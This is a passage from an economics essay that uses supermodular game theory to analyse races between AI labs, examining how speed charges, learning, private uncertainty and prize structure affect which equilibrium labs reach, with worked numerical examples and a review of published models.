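Milgrom and Roberts study an arms race in which each country's benefit depends on the difference between its own stock of weapons and its opponent's. When the two stocks are equal, the difference is zero, so one more weapon brings the same benefit however many weapons the countries have. If the marginal cost rises with the number of weapons, it can equal that benefit at only one level. The race therefore has a single symmetric equilibrium, and the highest and lowest equilibria coincide.

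An AI race could have a single equilibrium if labs cared only about their lead. Suppose a lab level with its rival gains 0.8 from each extra unit of speed, this gain shrinks as its lead grows, and its own marginal cost is x, as before. With a speed charge of t, the only equilibrium is x = 0.8 − t. A charge of 0.08 therefore reduces both labs' speed from 0.8 to 0.72, and both the direction and the size of the change are certain. The speeds are still strategic complements, but the slope of the best reply is below 1 everywhere. Vives points out that several equilibria arise when complementarities are strong enough to push this slope above 1 at some candidate equilibrium, as they do at the centre of the S-shaped curve. Much of the uncertainty about a speed charge therefore comes from how strongly labs respond to each other, which is an empirical question about the industry.

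### Comparing whole sets of equilibria

Economists have looked for results that cover more than the highest and lowest equilibria. The traditional method, differentiating the equilibrium conditions, stops working once the equilibrium it tracks vanishes. In *Comparing Equilibria*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) developed an approach that relies on order alone and needs only some of the traditional assumptions. It applies to discrete changes and allows for several equilibria, including ones that do not vary smoothly. One can therefore compare a charge of 0.08 with a charge of 0.10, even though the two upper equilibria disappear between them, but the comparison still shows only where the highest and lowest equilibria are.

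A government would rather know that every equilibrium with the charge is at least as slow as every equilibrium without it. The charge could then not speed the labs up, whichever equilibria they played before and after it, even if they switched from the old lowest equilibrium to the new highest one. Echenique and Sabarwal (2003), in *Strong comparative statics of equilibria*, give a sufficient condition for such a comparison in games of strategic complements. They also adapt a standard algorithm to compute the smallest parameter change that achieves it.

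For this to hold in general, the new highest equilibrium must be no faster than the old lowest one. In the two-lab example the old lowest equilibrium is 0, so the charge has to eliminate every equilibrium above 0, which takes a charge of more than 0.096. With a charge of 0.10, crossing out options that do worse whatever the rival does rules out speeds above 0.90, then above 0.87, 0.86 and 0.84, and so on down to 0. Correct reasoning about each other's incentives would then be enough to make the labs pace, even if they had never settled into an equilibrium.

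The condition is easier to meet when the labs start from a policy that leaves them only a fast equilibrium. With a subsidy of 0.10 per unit of speed, racing is the only equilibrium in the example. After the subsidy is repealed, the equilibria are again 0, 0.5 and 1, none of which is faster than the old one. But the labs may keep racing, so even this strong comparison does not guarantee a slowdown.

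Che, Kim and Kojima (2021), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, regard a comparison of every new equilibrium with every old one as the most natural, but virtually impossible to obtain for games in general. They consider two less demanding ways to rank sets. One is the strong set order. Applied to a charge, it requires that for any equilibrium without the charge and any equilibrium with it, the faster of the two is an equilibrium without the charge and the slower is an equilibrium with it. The example fails this test at a charge of 0.04, because 0.5 is an equilibrium without the charge and 0.58 is an equilibrium with it, but 0.58, the faster of the two, is not an equilibrium without the charge.

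The weak set order requires only that for every old equilibrium there is a new one that is no faster, and for every new equilibrium there is an old one that is no slower. The example satisfies this because speed 0 is always in the new set and speed 1 is always in the old. When a highest and a lowest equilibrium exist, the weak set order holds exactly when neither is faster than before. Che and colleagues show that the weak set order holds under weaker assumptions than the earlier theory used. They see no obvious way to recover the strong set order by strengthening the complementarities, short of assuming that the equilibrium is unique.

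Comparing the sets of equilibria before and after a change may also fail to show whether output rises. Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Monotone Comparative Statics*, describe two partners whose output depends on whichever of them contributes less. Any pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, since neither partner gains from working harder than the other. If each can choose an effort between 0 and 1, and output is twice the smaller contribution, equilibrium output can be anything from 0 to 2. That range stays the same even if one partner becomes 25 per cent more productive. Theorem 6 does not apply, because the more productive partner can now match the other with less effort, which violates A5. Balbus and colleagues instead follow how the partners adapt from where they started. If they start in an equilibrium, long-run output is never lower than it was before the change.

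### Which equilibrium the labs prefer

The labs' payoffs also differ across the equilibria. With no charge, each lab gets 0 in the slowest equilibrium, −0.625 in the middle one and −1 in the fastest, so both labs prefer slower equilibria to faster ones.

Theorem 7 of Milgrom and Roberts gives the general condition for such a ranking. Suppose a lab going at full speed would be worse off whenever its rivals sped up. Then, if every lab is at least as fast in one equilibrium as in another, this lab does at least as well in the slower one. If the condition holds for every lab, they all do at least as well in the lowest equilibrium as in any other.

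The condition is stated only for a lab at full speed because payoffs have increasing differences. A rival's extra speed makes going fast more rewarding, so it hurts a fast lab less than a slow one. If it hurts a lab at full speed, it therefore hurts the lab at any speed. In the example, the effect of a slightly faster rival on a lab at full speed is 6x_j(1 − x_j) − 1.5. The first term is never more than 1.5, so the effect is never positive.

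The proof takes two steps. When both labs race, lab 1 gets −1. If lab 2 drops to speed 0 while lab 1 keeps racing, lab 1's payoff rises to −0.5, because a fast rival no longer harms it. If lab 1 then switches to its best reply, which is also speed 0, its payoff rises again, to 0. Both steps work for any two equilibria that can be ranked by speed, since the slower equilibrium consists of best replies.

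The ranking depends on the harm term, 1.5x_j, which does not affect where the equilibria are. Without it, the payoffs at the same three equilibria become 0, 0.125 and 0.5, so both labs prefer to race. We therefore cannot tell whether labs prefer racing just from seeing them race.

Theorem 7 implies that if rivals' higher choices benefit some players and hurt others, the highest equilibrium is the best for the players who benefit and the worst for those who are hurt. Suppose a chipmaker joins the game and decides how much capacity to build, and suppose its capacity and the labs' speeds reinforce each other. The chipmaker earns more when the labs go fast, so it would favour the highest equilibrium. Labs would favour the lowest if they suffer from each other's speed and gain too little from the extra capacity to make up for it.

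Theorem 7 compares equilibria under a single policy, but the payoff formula also shows how the charge itself affects the labs. In the example, substituting the equilibrium condition into the formula gives each lab a payoff of x²/2 − 1.5x at every equilibrium, which falls as x rises. A charge of 0.08 moves the highest equilibrium from 1 to 0.88 and raises each lab's payoff from −1 to about −0.93, even though the labs pay the charge and get none of the money back. Two labs that expect to race would therefore both vote for a charge that applies to both. At the middle equilibrium, the charge speeds the labs up and lowers each lab's payoff from −0.625 to about −0.79.

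These payoffs leave out the effects on people outside the game. Accidents may harm the public, and patients may get a new treatment sooner if labs go faster. When rivals' speed hurts both labs and the public, everyone is best off in the slowest equilibrium. But labs may benefit from each other's speed, for instance because they learn from each other's research. They could then all prefer the fastest equilibrium even if it is the worst one for everyone else.

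## How labs come to one equilibrium rather than another

Both labs in the example are better off if both pace than if both race, but a lab that expects its rival to race will still race. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they form expectations about each other. Economists have two main theories of this. In one, firms learn from what their rivals have done, so the outcome depends on where they start. In the other, each firm has slightly different private information about the payoffs, which can leave only one equilibrium. The two theories can imply very different speed charges to end a race.

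### Learning from a rival's past speed

Under the simplest learning rule, each lab assumes that its rival will repeat its last speed and chooses the best reply. If both labs start at 0.55 with no charge, they move to 0.57, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.74, and are above 0.99 after eight rounds. With a charge of 0.04 and the same start, they move to 0.53, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.43, and reach 0 in the eighth round.

Labs that start at a common speed above the middle equilibrium end up at the highest equilibrium, and labs that start below it end up at the lowest. A charge of 0.04 raises the middle equilibrium from 0.50 to 0.58, and a charge of 0.08 raises it to 0.69. Under this rule, the charge widens the range of starting speeds that lead to slow development, so the rise in the middle equilibrium is not the perverse effect it appeared to be.

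The speed a forecaster should expect also depends on how likely the labs are to reach each equilibrium. If the forecaster gives each equilibrium a one-in-three chance, the average speed rises slightly with the charge. If the forecaster instead assumes that the labs all start at the same speed, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and then adjust, the expected final speed falls from 0.50 with no charge to 0.40 with a charge of 0.04 and 0.28 with a charge of 0.08.

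The economist Augustin Cournot used this learning rule in 1838. Milgrom and Roberts object that it is arbitrary and assumes "extreme foolishness", since players can repeatedly make the same forecasting mistake. They therefore study a much wider class of learning processes, called adaptive dynamics. A process belongs to this class if players eventually drop any choice that does worse than some other choice against everything in the range of their rivals' recent play. The class includes Cournot's rule, Bayesian learning and fictitious play, in which a player uses how often a rival has made each choice as the probability that it will make that choice next.

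Theorem 8 of Milgrom and Roberts shows that every such process in a supermodular game ends up in the range from the lowest to the highest equilibrium, or arbitrarily close to it. The proof applies the crossing-out argument behind Theorem 5 over time. After the labs have spent long enough seeing only speeds that survive one round of crossing out, they also drop the speeds that the next round rules out. Many other games lack this property. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle for ever.

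Under a charge of 0.10, speed 0 is the only equilibrium, so every adaptive process takes the labs there. When several equilibria exist, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the labs settle at any of them. Suppose there is no charge, and lab 1 starts at speed 0.3 and lab 2 at 0.9. If both adjust at the same time, lab 1 jumps to 0.97 while lab 2 drops to 0.22. They keep swapping places, until one is racing and the other is at 0, with the roles reversing at each adjustment. If they take turns instead, both end up racing when lab 1 moves first, because it speeds up to match its fast rival, and both end up pacing when lab 2 moves first.

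### Why learning cannot turn a charge into a speed-up

If the labs are already at an equilibrium when the government introduces a charge, learning cannot take them to a faster one. Each lab's old speed was a best reply to the other's, and the charge cannot raise that best reply, so neither lab speeds up in the first round. In every later round, each lab is replying to a rival no faster than before, so again neither speeds up. The speeds therefore converge to an equilibrium no faster than the old one.

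Vives points out that this result holds even if the old equilibrium was unstable or no longer exists. For example, labs at a speed of 0.5 are in the middle equilibrium when there is no charge. After a charge of 0.04, they move to 0.46, then 0.40, then 0.31, and reach 0 in the sixth round, even though the charge raises the middle equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos note that the result extends to other adaptive dynamics, including fictitious play.

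So if pacing labs began to race after a charge of 0.04, learning would not explain the change. Something else, such as alarming news about a rival, would have had to change what they expected of each other. A government that sees labs speed up in this way has reason to look for another cause before blaming the charge.

The same reasoning shows why an equilibrium that rises with the charge is a poor prediction. Suppose the labs are expected to follow the middle equilibrium as the charge increases smoothly. Each small increase leaves the labs slightly below the new middle equilibrium, and learning then moves them further down. The middle equilibrium is therefore unstable, because a small gap grows instead of closing. Without a charge, the best-reply curve has a slope of 1.5 at the middle equilibrium, so if both labs are 0.01 below it, they will be 0.015 below it in the next round and more than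 0.02 below it in the round after that.

Echenique (2000), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle*, proved in general that if the equilibrium a theory picks out varies continuously with the policy but moves in the wrong direction, the theory is picking out unstable equilibria. The correspondence principle is Paul Samuelson's earlier idea that one can find out how an equilibrium responds to a change by assuming that it is stable. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, proved a partial converse. Under extra regularity conditions, if the equilibrium a theory picks out moves in the right direction, the theory is picking out stable equilibria.

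In the example, the slow and fast equilibria are both stable when the charge is 0.04, so a prediction that jumps from one to the other at that charge does not conflict with Echenique's principle. The principle rules out the middle equilibrium but doesn't help choose between the other two.

### Charges that outlast their repeal

Because the starting point matters, a temporary charge can have a permanent effect, which economists call hysteresis. Suppose both labs are racing and the government introduces a charge of 0.10. The labs slow to speed 0, but only after 38 rounds.

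| Round after the charge begins | Speed of both labs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 34 | 0.51 |
| 35 | 0.42 |
| 38 | 0 |

Once the labs' speeds reach 0, the government can lift the charge and they will stay there, since 0 is also an equilibrium without it. The government can also lift the charge sooner, after round 35, when the labs have fallen below 0.5 and will keep slowing on their own. If it lifts the charge one round earlier, at 0.51, the labs go back to racing.

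The labs spend most of this time near a speed of 0.79, where the two upper equilibria vanished. There, each lab's best reply is only slightly below its rival's speed, so the speeds hardly change from one round to the next. An official who reviewed the policy after ten rounds would see a modest slowdown that seemed to be levelling off, and might conclude that the charge had already had its full effect.

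Adjustment costs can also hide a policy's full effect at first. A lab that has signed contracts for data centres may be unable to slow down much in the short run. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (2025) proves that, for a wide range of adjustment costs and under the usual complementarity assumptions, the long-run response to a shock is greater than the short-run response.

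A larger charge would work much faster. At 0.20, the labs' speeds fall to 0.80, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.42 in successive rounds, so the government can lift the charge after four rounds instead of 35. Nobody knows how long a round is, but if labs reconsidered their speed twice a year, 35 rounds would take more than seventeen years and four rounds would take two years. A smaller charge can fail however long it lasts. At 0.08, the labs settle at a speed of 0.88 and return to full speed after repeal.

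Hysteresis can also keep labs racing. A subsidy of 0.10 per unit of speed removes every equilibrium except racing, and if it lasts at least 35 rounds, labs that had been pacing will keep racing after it ends. An investment boom or a war scare could have the same effect if it raised the marginal return to speed by as much for as long. Labs that pace without any charge will therefore keep pacing only if shocks are small or brief.

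### Labs that look ahead

All of these numbers come from assuming that each lab responds to the other's past speed and ignores how its own speed will affect the other's next choice. That assumption is reasonable when there are thousands of firms, each with little influence, but less so in a race between two labs, where each strongly influences the other.

Suppose both labs are racing without a charge, so each gets −1 per round. Lab 1 drops to speed 0 and gets −1.5 for one round. Lab 2's best reply to speed 0 is also speed 0, so it drops in the next round, and both get 0 from then on. Lab 1 has given up 0.5 once to gain 1 in every later round. A patient lab that trusted its rival to respond this way would end the race by itself, without any policy. It would be less willing to try if it had several rivals, since the others might keep each other racing, or if it doubted that rivals could see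 how much it had slowed down.

Learning also needs a reasonably stable game. Milgrom and Roberts distinguish games played "without precedent and among strangers", where players have to reason from the rules and general knowledge, from settled institutions, where past behaviour is a good guide. They think most games fall in between. The leading AI labs have watched each other for years, but each generation of models can change the value of speed, so what a lab has learned about its rivals in one generation may be wrong in the next. A learning process that takes 38 rounds will not finish if the payoffs change every few rounds.

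### How slight private uncertainty selects an equilibrium

The other theory explains which equilibrium players reach without relying on their history. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two choices, reasoning about the other player's information leaves only one outcome as the errors approach zero.

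Suppose the labs can choose only speed 0 (pacing) or speed 1 (racing). Let g be what a lab gains by racing instead of pacing when its rival races. In the example, g is 0.5 − t, where t is the charge. When the rival paces, the gain is −0.5 − t, or g − 1. Carlsson and van Damme's investment example, which *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through in detail, has the same pattern of gains.

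If both labs know g exactly, each does better by racing when g is above 1 and by pacing when g is below 0, whatever its rival does. When g is between 0 and 1, both labs racing and both labs pacing are equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the labs will play.

Now suppose that neither lab knows g exactly. Each has its own estimate, equal to g plus a random error, and every value of g seemed equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that each lab races if its estimate is above some cut-off and paces otherwise. A lab whose estimate is at the cut-off knows that its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will race. Its expected gain from racing is the average of g and g − 1, which is its estimate minus one half. A lab at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two speeds, so the cut-off can only be 0.5.

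Reasoning inward from the extreme cases eliminates the other rules. A lab with an estimate below 0 will pace whatever it believes about its rival. A lab with an estimate slightly above 0 knows this, and knows that its rival's estimate could well be below 0, so racing looks too risky. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same is true for any estimate up to about 0.15. Given that, pacing is also right for estimates up to 0.25, then up to 0.31, and eventually for every estimate below 0.5. The same reasoning runs down from 1 through 0.85, 0.75 and 0.69, and shows that a lab should race whenever its estimate is above 0.5.

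Since g is 0.5 − t, any positive charge puts g below the cut-off, so both labs pace when the errors are tiny. A simpler way to reach the same answer is to assume that each lab thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pace. The lab's expected gain from racing is then −t, which is negative whenever there is a charge. Morris and Shin recommend this shortcut because it gives the right answer without the labs, or the economist studying them, having to work through the whole chain of reasoning.

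The errors have to be small relative to the charge. If the charge is 0.04 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, each lab has about a one-in-three chance of an estimate high enough to make it race. If the standard deviation is 0.01, that chance is close to zero.

Small charges look far more effective if labs decide afresh under private uncertainty than if they are stuck in a habit of racing and have to learn to pace. Labs that are already racing and can choose any speed between 0 and 1 learn to pace only if the charge is above 0.096. The difference is even greater if they can choose only 0 or 1. A lab facing a racing rival then keeps racing until the charge passes 0.5, whereas under private uncertainty any positive charge is enough to make labs pace.

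### Risk dominance

The equilibrium that survives is the one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call risk-dominant. Each lab has a threshold, which is how likely its rival must be to race before racing is worthwhile. According to Oyama's *Global Games* (2024), racing is risk-dominant when the two labs' thresholds add up to less than 1, and pacing is risk-dominant when they add up to more than 1. In the example, each lab's threshold is 0.5 plus any charge it pays, so the sum is 1 plus the two charges.

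Risk dominance settles a case that Theorem 6 left open, in which a government charges lab 1 and subsidises lab 2. In the two-speed version, only the charge minus the subsidy matters. A charge of 0.08 on one lab and a subsidy of 0.05 to the other select pacing, while a charge of 0.05 and a subsidy of 0.08 select racing. If the charge and the subsidy are equal, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

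The selected equilibrium need not be the one the labs prefer. With a subsidy of 0.04 per unit of speed, racing is risk-dominant and each lab gets −0.96, though each would get 0 if both paced. The harm each lab suffers from its rival's speed does not affect which equilibrium is selected. Morris and Shin see the same pattern in bank runs, where fear of what others will do can force an outcome that everyone wants to avoid.

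Another way to select an equilibrium is to keep only those that survive small mistakes. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives a supermodular game in which this test removes the equilibrium with the highest choices and keeps the one with the lowest. The test would not help choose between the two labs' equilibria, because in every equilibrium each lab's speed is the only best reply to its rival's. If the rival sometimes makes a small mistake, the best reply moves only slightly.

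### More speeds, more labs and shared information

Real labs can choose among more than two speeds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theory to any number of players and choices. They found that only one outcome still remains as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed.

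Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that for a given game, the distribution of errors is the only detail of the players' uncertainty that affects which equilibrium is selected. For instance, it doesn't matter whether the labs are unsure about the profits from coming first or about the cost of an accident. They also warn that adding a third choice can change which of the original two equilibria is selected. In their example, lenders who can only withdraw or extend unsecured loans choose to withdraw, but if they can also offer loans against collateral, they extend the unsecured loans.

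Basteck and colleagues' method for checking such cases is to split a game into smaller ones. Suppose the two labs can choose 0, 0.5 or 1, and compare 0 with 0.5 alone. Moving up to 0.5 changes a lab's payoff by −0.125 − 0.5t if its rival is at 0, and by 0.125 − 0.5t if its rival is at 0.5. If the rival is equally likely to be at either speed, the average change is −0.5t, so any positive charge favours the lower speed. The comparison between 0.5 and 1 gives the same numbers. Since both comparisons favour the lower speed, any positive charge still selects speed 0.

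The answer is less certain when labs have more speeds to choose from or differ more from one another. According to a summary that Oyama reproduces, the distribution of errors never matters for two identical players with two or three choices each, but it can when they have four. For players who differ, it can matter with as few as three players and two choices each. There are several leading labs, and they are unequal, so the equilibrium that the theory selects for them may well depend on the distribution of errors, which nobody knows.

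The theory also requires that labs rely mostly on private information. Vives illustrates this with a large population of firms deciding whether to adopt a technology. Each firm's benefit equals the share of firms that adopt, and the firms' costs vary around a publicly known average. If the correlation between any two firms' costs is 0.5, a single equilibrium is guaranteed when the standard deviation of costs is above about 0.23. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.09. Above these thresholds, a firm that learns its own cost remains very unsure how many others will adopt, so its decision depends little on the rule they follow. Below them, each firm can infer a good deal about the others from the public average, and several equilibria can return. They also return if costs are perfectly correlated, because each firm then knows every other firm's cost.

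AI labs see the same published test results and the same reports of rivals' revenue and spending. Morris and Shin note that public news can have more influence than its content warrants, because each reader also learns what the others have read. If labs base their decisions mainly on such news, they may be able to coordinate on either racing or pacing, and a small charge would no longer determine which.

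### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people reach equilibrium in such games. For *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, Chen and Gazzale (2004) ran 27 sessions with 324 students at the University of Michigan. In each session, six students played a producer whose output harmed another firm, and six played the harmed firm. Over 60 rounds, with a new random partner each time, both players named a price for the harm between 0 and 40, and the producer then chose how much to make. In the only equilibrium, both players name a price of 16.

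The researchers varied a penalty that the second firm paid if its price differed from the producer's. The game was supermodular when this penalty's parameter was 20 or more. The table gives the share of prices within 1 of the equilibrium over the last 20 rounds, in the sessions where the producer's penalty parameter was 20.

| Penalty parameter for the other firm | Producers | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
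| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 44% | 65% |

Players did much better when the game was supermodular than when it was far from supermodular. But moving from slightly below the threshold for supermodularity to the threshold made no significant difference, and neither did moving well beyond it. This is encouraging for applying the theory to industries that only roughly meet its conditions.

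Even with the largest penalty, under a third of prices were exactly at the equilibrium after 40 rounds of practice. The students knew both players' payoffs, and the payoffs never changed. Labs have neither advantage, so they are likely to be further from equilibrium than the students.

Studying how people choose among equilibria requires a game with more than one. Chen and Gazzale describe such an experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker, in which some of the two-firm markets had an unstable equilibrium in the interior and a stable one at each end of the range, as in the two-lab example. As Echenique's principle suggests, the players did not settle at the unstable equilibrium. But they did not settle at either of the stable ones, so stability alone was not enough to predict where they would go.

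Minimum-effort games, like the partnership that Balbus and colleagues describe, test selection more directly. Suppose each partner chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and receives the smaller of the two efforts minus a cost of c per unit of their own. Any pair of equal efforts is then an equilibrium for every c between 0 and 1, so raising the cost within that range moves none of the equilibria, and Theorem 8 sets no limit on what the partners will do. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, derives tighter limits that depend on the starting point. If each partner replies to the other's last effort, they swap efforts in every round and stay within the range of their two starting efforts, whatever the cost.

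Private uncertainty gives a different prediction. A partner who thinks the other is equally likely to choose a higher or a lower effort expects to gain 0.5 − c from each extra unit of effort, because the unit gains 1 − c if the other's effort is higher and loses c if it is lower. The partners should therefore choose the highest effort when c is below 0.5 and the lowest when it is above. In laboratory versions of the game, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found that people chose higher efforts when c was low and lower efforts when it was high. Basteck and colleagues also cite experiments by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels in which the global-games selection was useful for predicting what people did. If AI labs behave the same way, a speed charge could slow them even in a game where it doesn't move any equilibrium.

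## Whether models of AI races satisfy the conditions

Theorem 6 and the results on learning depend on assumption A4, which implies that a faster rival never lowers a lab's marginal return to speed. The two-lab formula satisfies A4 by design, so the models of arms races, patent races and AI races that economists have built for other purposes are a better test of whether the assumption is reasonable. Some satisfy it everywhere, and others only while the competitors are close together.

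### Arms races and patent races

In the arms race that Milgrom and Roberts study, country i holds x_i weapons and earns

B(x_i − x_j) − C(x_i)

where B is the benefit of being ahead and C is the cost. The marginal return to weapons is B′(x_i − x_j) − C′(x_i). Differentiating this with respect to the rival's stock, x_j, gives the cross-partial:

−B″(x_i − x_j)

The cost drops out of the cross-partial, so it can have any shape. If B is concave, meaning each further step ahead is worth less than the last, then B″ is zero or negative and the cross-partial is zero or positive. When a rival catches up, a country's lead shrinks, so an extra weapon is worth more to it.

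Concavity is a strong assumption for a lab that is behind. Suppose most of a market goes to whichever lab is ahead. A lab that is far behind gains little from one more step, and more from each step as it catches up, so B is convex for that lab. The cross-partial is then negative, and when the leader speeds up, the trailing lab has less reason to speed up too.

Milgrom and Roberts also study a version that runs over many periods, in which weapons accumulate through investment and wear out. This game is supermodular if one compares the countries' plans by their stock of weapons at each date, but not if one compares them by investment. A larger stock this year makes a larger stock next year cheaper to reach, so the stocks reinforce each other. Investments do not, because weapons bought this year already provide part of next year's lead. For AI labs, capability corresponds to the stock and speed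 to the investment. A many-period theorem of this kind would therefore give bounds on how capable the labs' systems are at each date, not on how fast the labs are moving.

Like the one-period race with rising marginal cost, this longer race has only one equilibrium. Countries with equal stocks gain B′(0) from an extra weapon in every period, less whatever has worn out. If δ is the fraction that wears out each period and ρ is the discount factor, investment I must satisfy

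C′(I) = B′(0)/(1 − ρ(1 − δ))

The right-hand side is a constant, so if marginal cost rises with investment, only one level of investment satisfies the equation. The highest and lowest equilibria of a symmetric game are symmetric, so here they are the same. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, and no selection is needed, even though the countries' choices are strategic complements.

Some games fail A4 only because of how one measures payoffs. Suppose going faster raises a lab's payoff from 10 to 12 against a slow rival, and from 5 to 6 against a fast one. The gain from speed falls from 2 to 1, which violates A4. But the lab gains 20 per cent either way, so it makes the same choice. The logarithm of its payoff also rises by the same amount in both cases, which A4 allows. As long as payoffs are positive, taking logarithms changes no best reply and no equilibrium.

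Milgrom and Roberts apply this method to Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of a patent race, in which firms compete to be first with an innovation. The game is not supermodular in its original form, but taking logarithms of the payoffs makes it so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume this property for the profits in their AI race. Each lab in their game can see and react when the other stops, and they warn that the equilibria need not form a lattice.

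### A race for a prize under a shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does not assume complementarity, so we can check when it holds. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and keeps to that share from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The research share therefore represents development speed. In the main model, Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, and the computing power left after both kinds of research serves customers.

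A lab with research share x finishes at date T(x), which is earlier when x is larger. Its research adds H(x)/N to the cumulative hazard, where N is the number of labs, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a secure value B and one lab also wins a prize Π. Lab n's payoff is

e^(−[H(x_1) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × e^(−rT(x_n)) × (Πp_n + B)

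The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, the second discounts the stake at a rate r until the lab finishes, and the third is the lab's expected stake. The lab's chance of winning the prize, p_n, depends on when it finishes relative to its rivals. Each month it finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ.

In the baseline there are three labs, the prize is three times the secure value, and κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research, which makes the speed of the race an input to the model, not a finding. At that speed the labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

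A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would set research at 0.06 per cent. The labs would then take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk. They would take far longer if computing power in the model did not double every six months. Most of the difference between this rule and the labs' own choices comes from competition for the prize. If a lottery decided the winner, each lab would independently choose 0.33 per cent, and the risk would be 12 per cent.

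### When a faster rival makes speed pay

The logarithm of lab n's payoff is

−[H(x_1) + … + H(x_N)]/N − rT(x_n) + ln(Πp_n + B)

A rival's hazard enters as a separate term, so it doesn't affect lab n's proportional gain from going faster. A reckless rival makes lab n worse off but gives it no reason to change its speed, and the labs' choices are linked only through the prize term.

Take two labs, and let p be one lab's chance of winning. Finishing slightly earlier raises the logarithm of its stake at a rate of κ times

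q(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

A faster rival lowers p. The lab's marginal return to speed therefore rises with its rival's speed if q rises as p falls, which means that q′(p) is negative. By the quotient rule, q′(p) has the same sign as

(1 − 2p)(B + Πp) − Πp(1 − p) = B(1 − 2p) − Πp²

So a faster rival makes speed more rewarding when

Πp² > B(1 − 2p)

When Π = 3B, this becomes 3p² + 2p − 1 > 0, or (3p − 1)(p + 1) > 0, which is true when p is above one third. A lab whose chance of winning is below one third slows down when its rival speeds up.

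When a rival speeds up, a lab's expected stake shrinks, so any given improvement in its chances is worth more relative to that stake. Extra speed also changes the odds more if the lab was ahead, because the contest becomes closer, and less if it was behind, because the contest becomes more lopsided. A lab far behind with a large secure value eases off, because it has little to gain by chasing the prize and its expected stake hardly shrinks.

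The same condition applies with more than two labs. If N labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the condition becomes Π/B > N(N − 2). Two equal labs always satisfy it. Three equal labs satisfy it only if the prize is more than three times the secure value, so Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where a small change in one lab's speed has no effect on the others' speeds.

| Prize divided by secure value | A faster rival makes a lab speed up if the lab's chance of winning is above | Largest number of equal labs that are complements |
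|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 2 |
| 8 | 25% | 3 |
| 15 | 20% | 4 |

Nobody knows this ratio for real labs. It would be low if the losers could still earn good profits from slightly weaker models, and high if the winner took nearly everything. Gan's calibration cannot determine it, because a research share of 50 per cent is consistent with either a large prize that depends weakly on speed or a smaller one that depends strongly on it. Gan assumed that the prize was half the industry's total value, which is the boundary for three labs. The condition always holds when there is no secure value, so one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which two labs split a prize, satisfies their assumption.

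A race can be fierce even if the labs' speeds don't reinforce each other. When the prize is three times the secure value, Gan finds that two labs spend 11 per cent on research, three spend 50 per cent, and four spend 95 per cent, the most they can. The incentive to go fast is therefore strongest with four labs. But four equal labs each have a 25 per cent chance of winning, which is below the threshold of one third, so a slightly faster rival would weaken that incentive.

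### When one lab cuts back

Gan also works out what happens if one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two adjust.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three used the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

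When one lab drops to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This fall in risk is about 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Gan cautions that these large changes do not establish complementarity, even though the rivals slow down as strategic complements would. In the formula for q, at Π = 3B, q is highest when p is one third, so a lab's incentive to chase the prize weakens as its chance of winning moves away from one third in either direction. If one lab almost drops out, each of the others has a chance of about one half, and this incentive falls by about 10 per cent. If one lab instead surged ahead and cut each rival's chance to 25 per cent, the incentive would fall by about 4 per cent, so the rivals would also slow down.

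### Policies that change how labs respond

A charge on research can turn complements into substitutes. Suppose Gan's three labs pay a fee for each unit of research, whether or not they survive or win. Each lab speeds up until the next unit adds just enough to its expected payoff to cover the fee. If a rival then goes slightly faster, the lab's proportional gain from research stays the same, because the baseline is on the boundary between complements and substitutes. But its expected payoff falls, since a catastrophe is more likely and the lab is less likely to win. The same proportional gain is then worth less than the fee, so the lab slows down.

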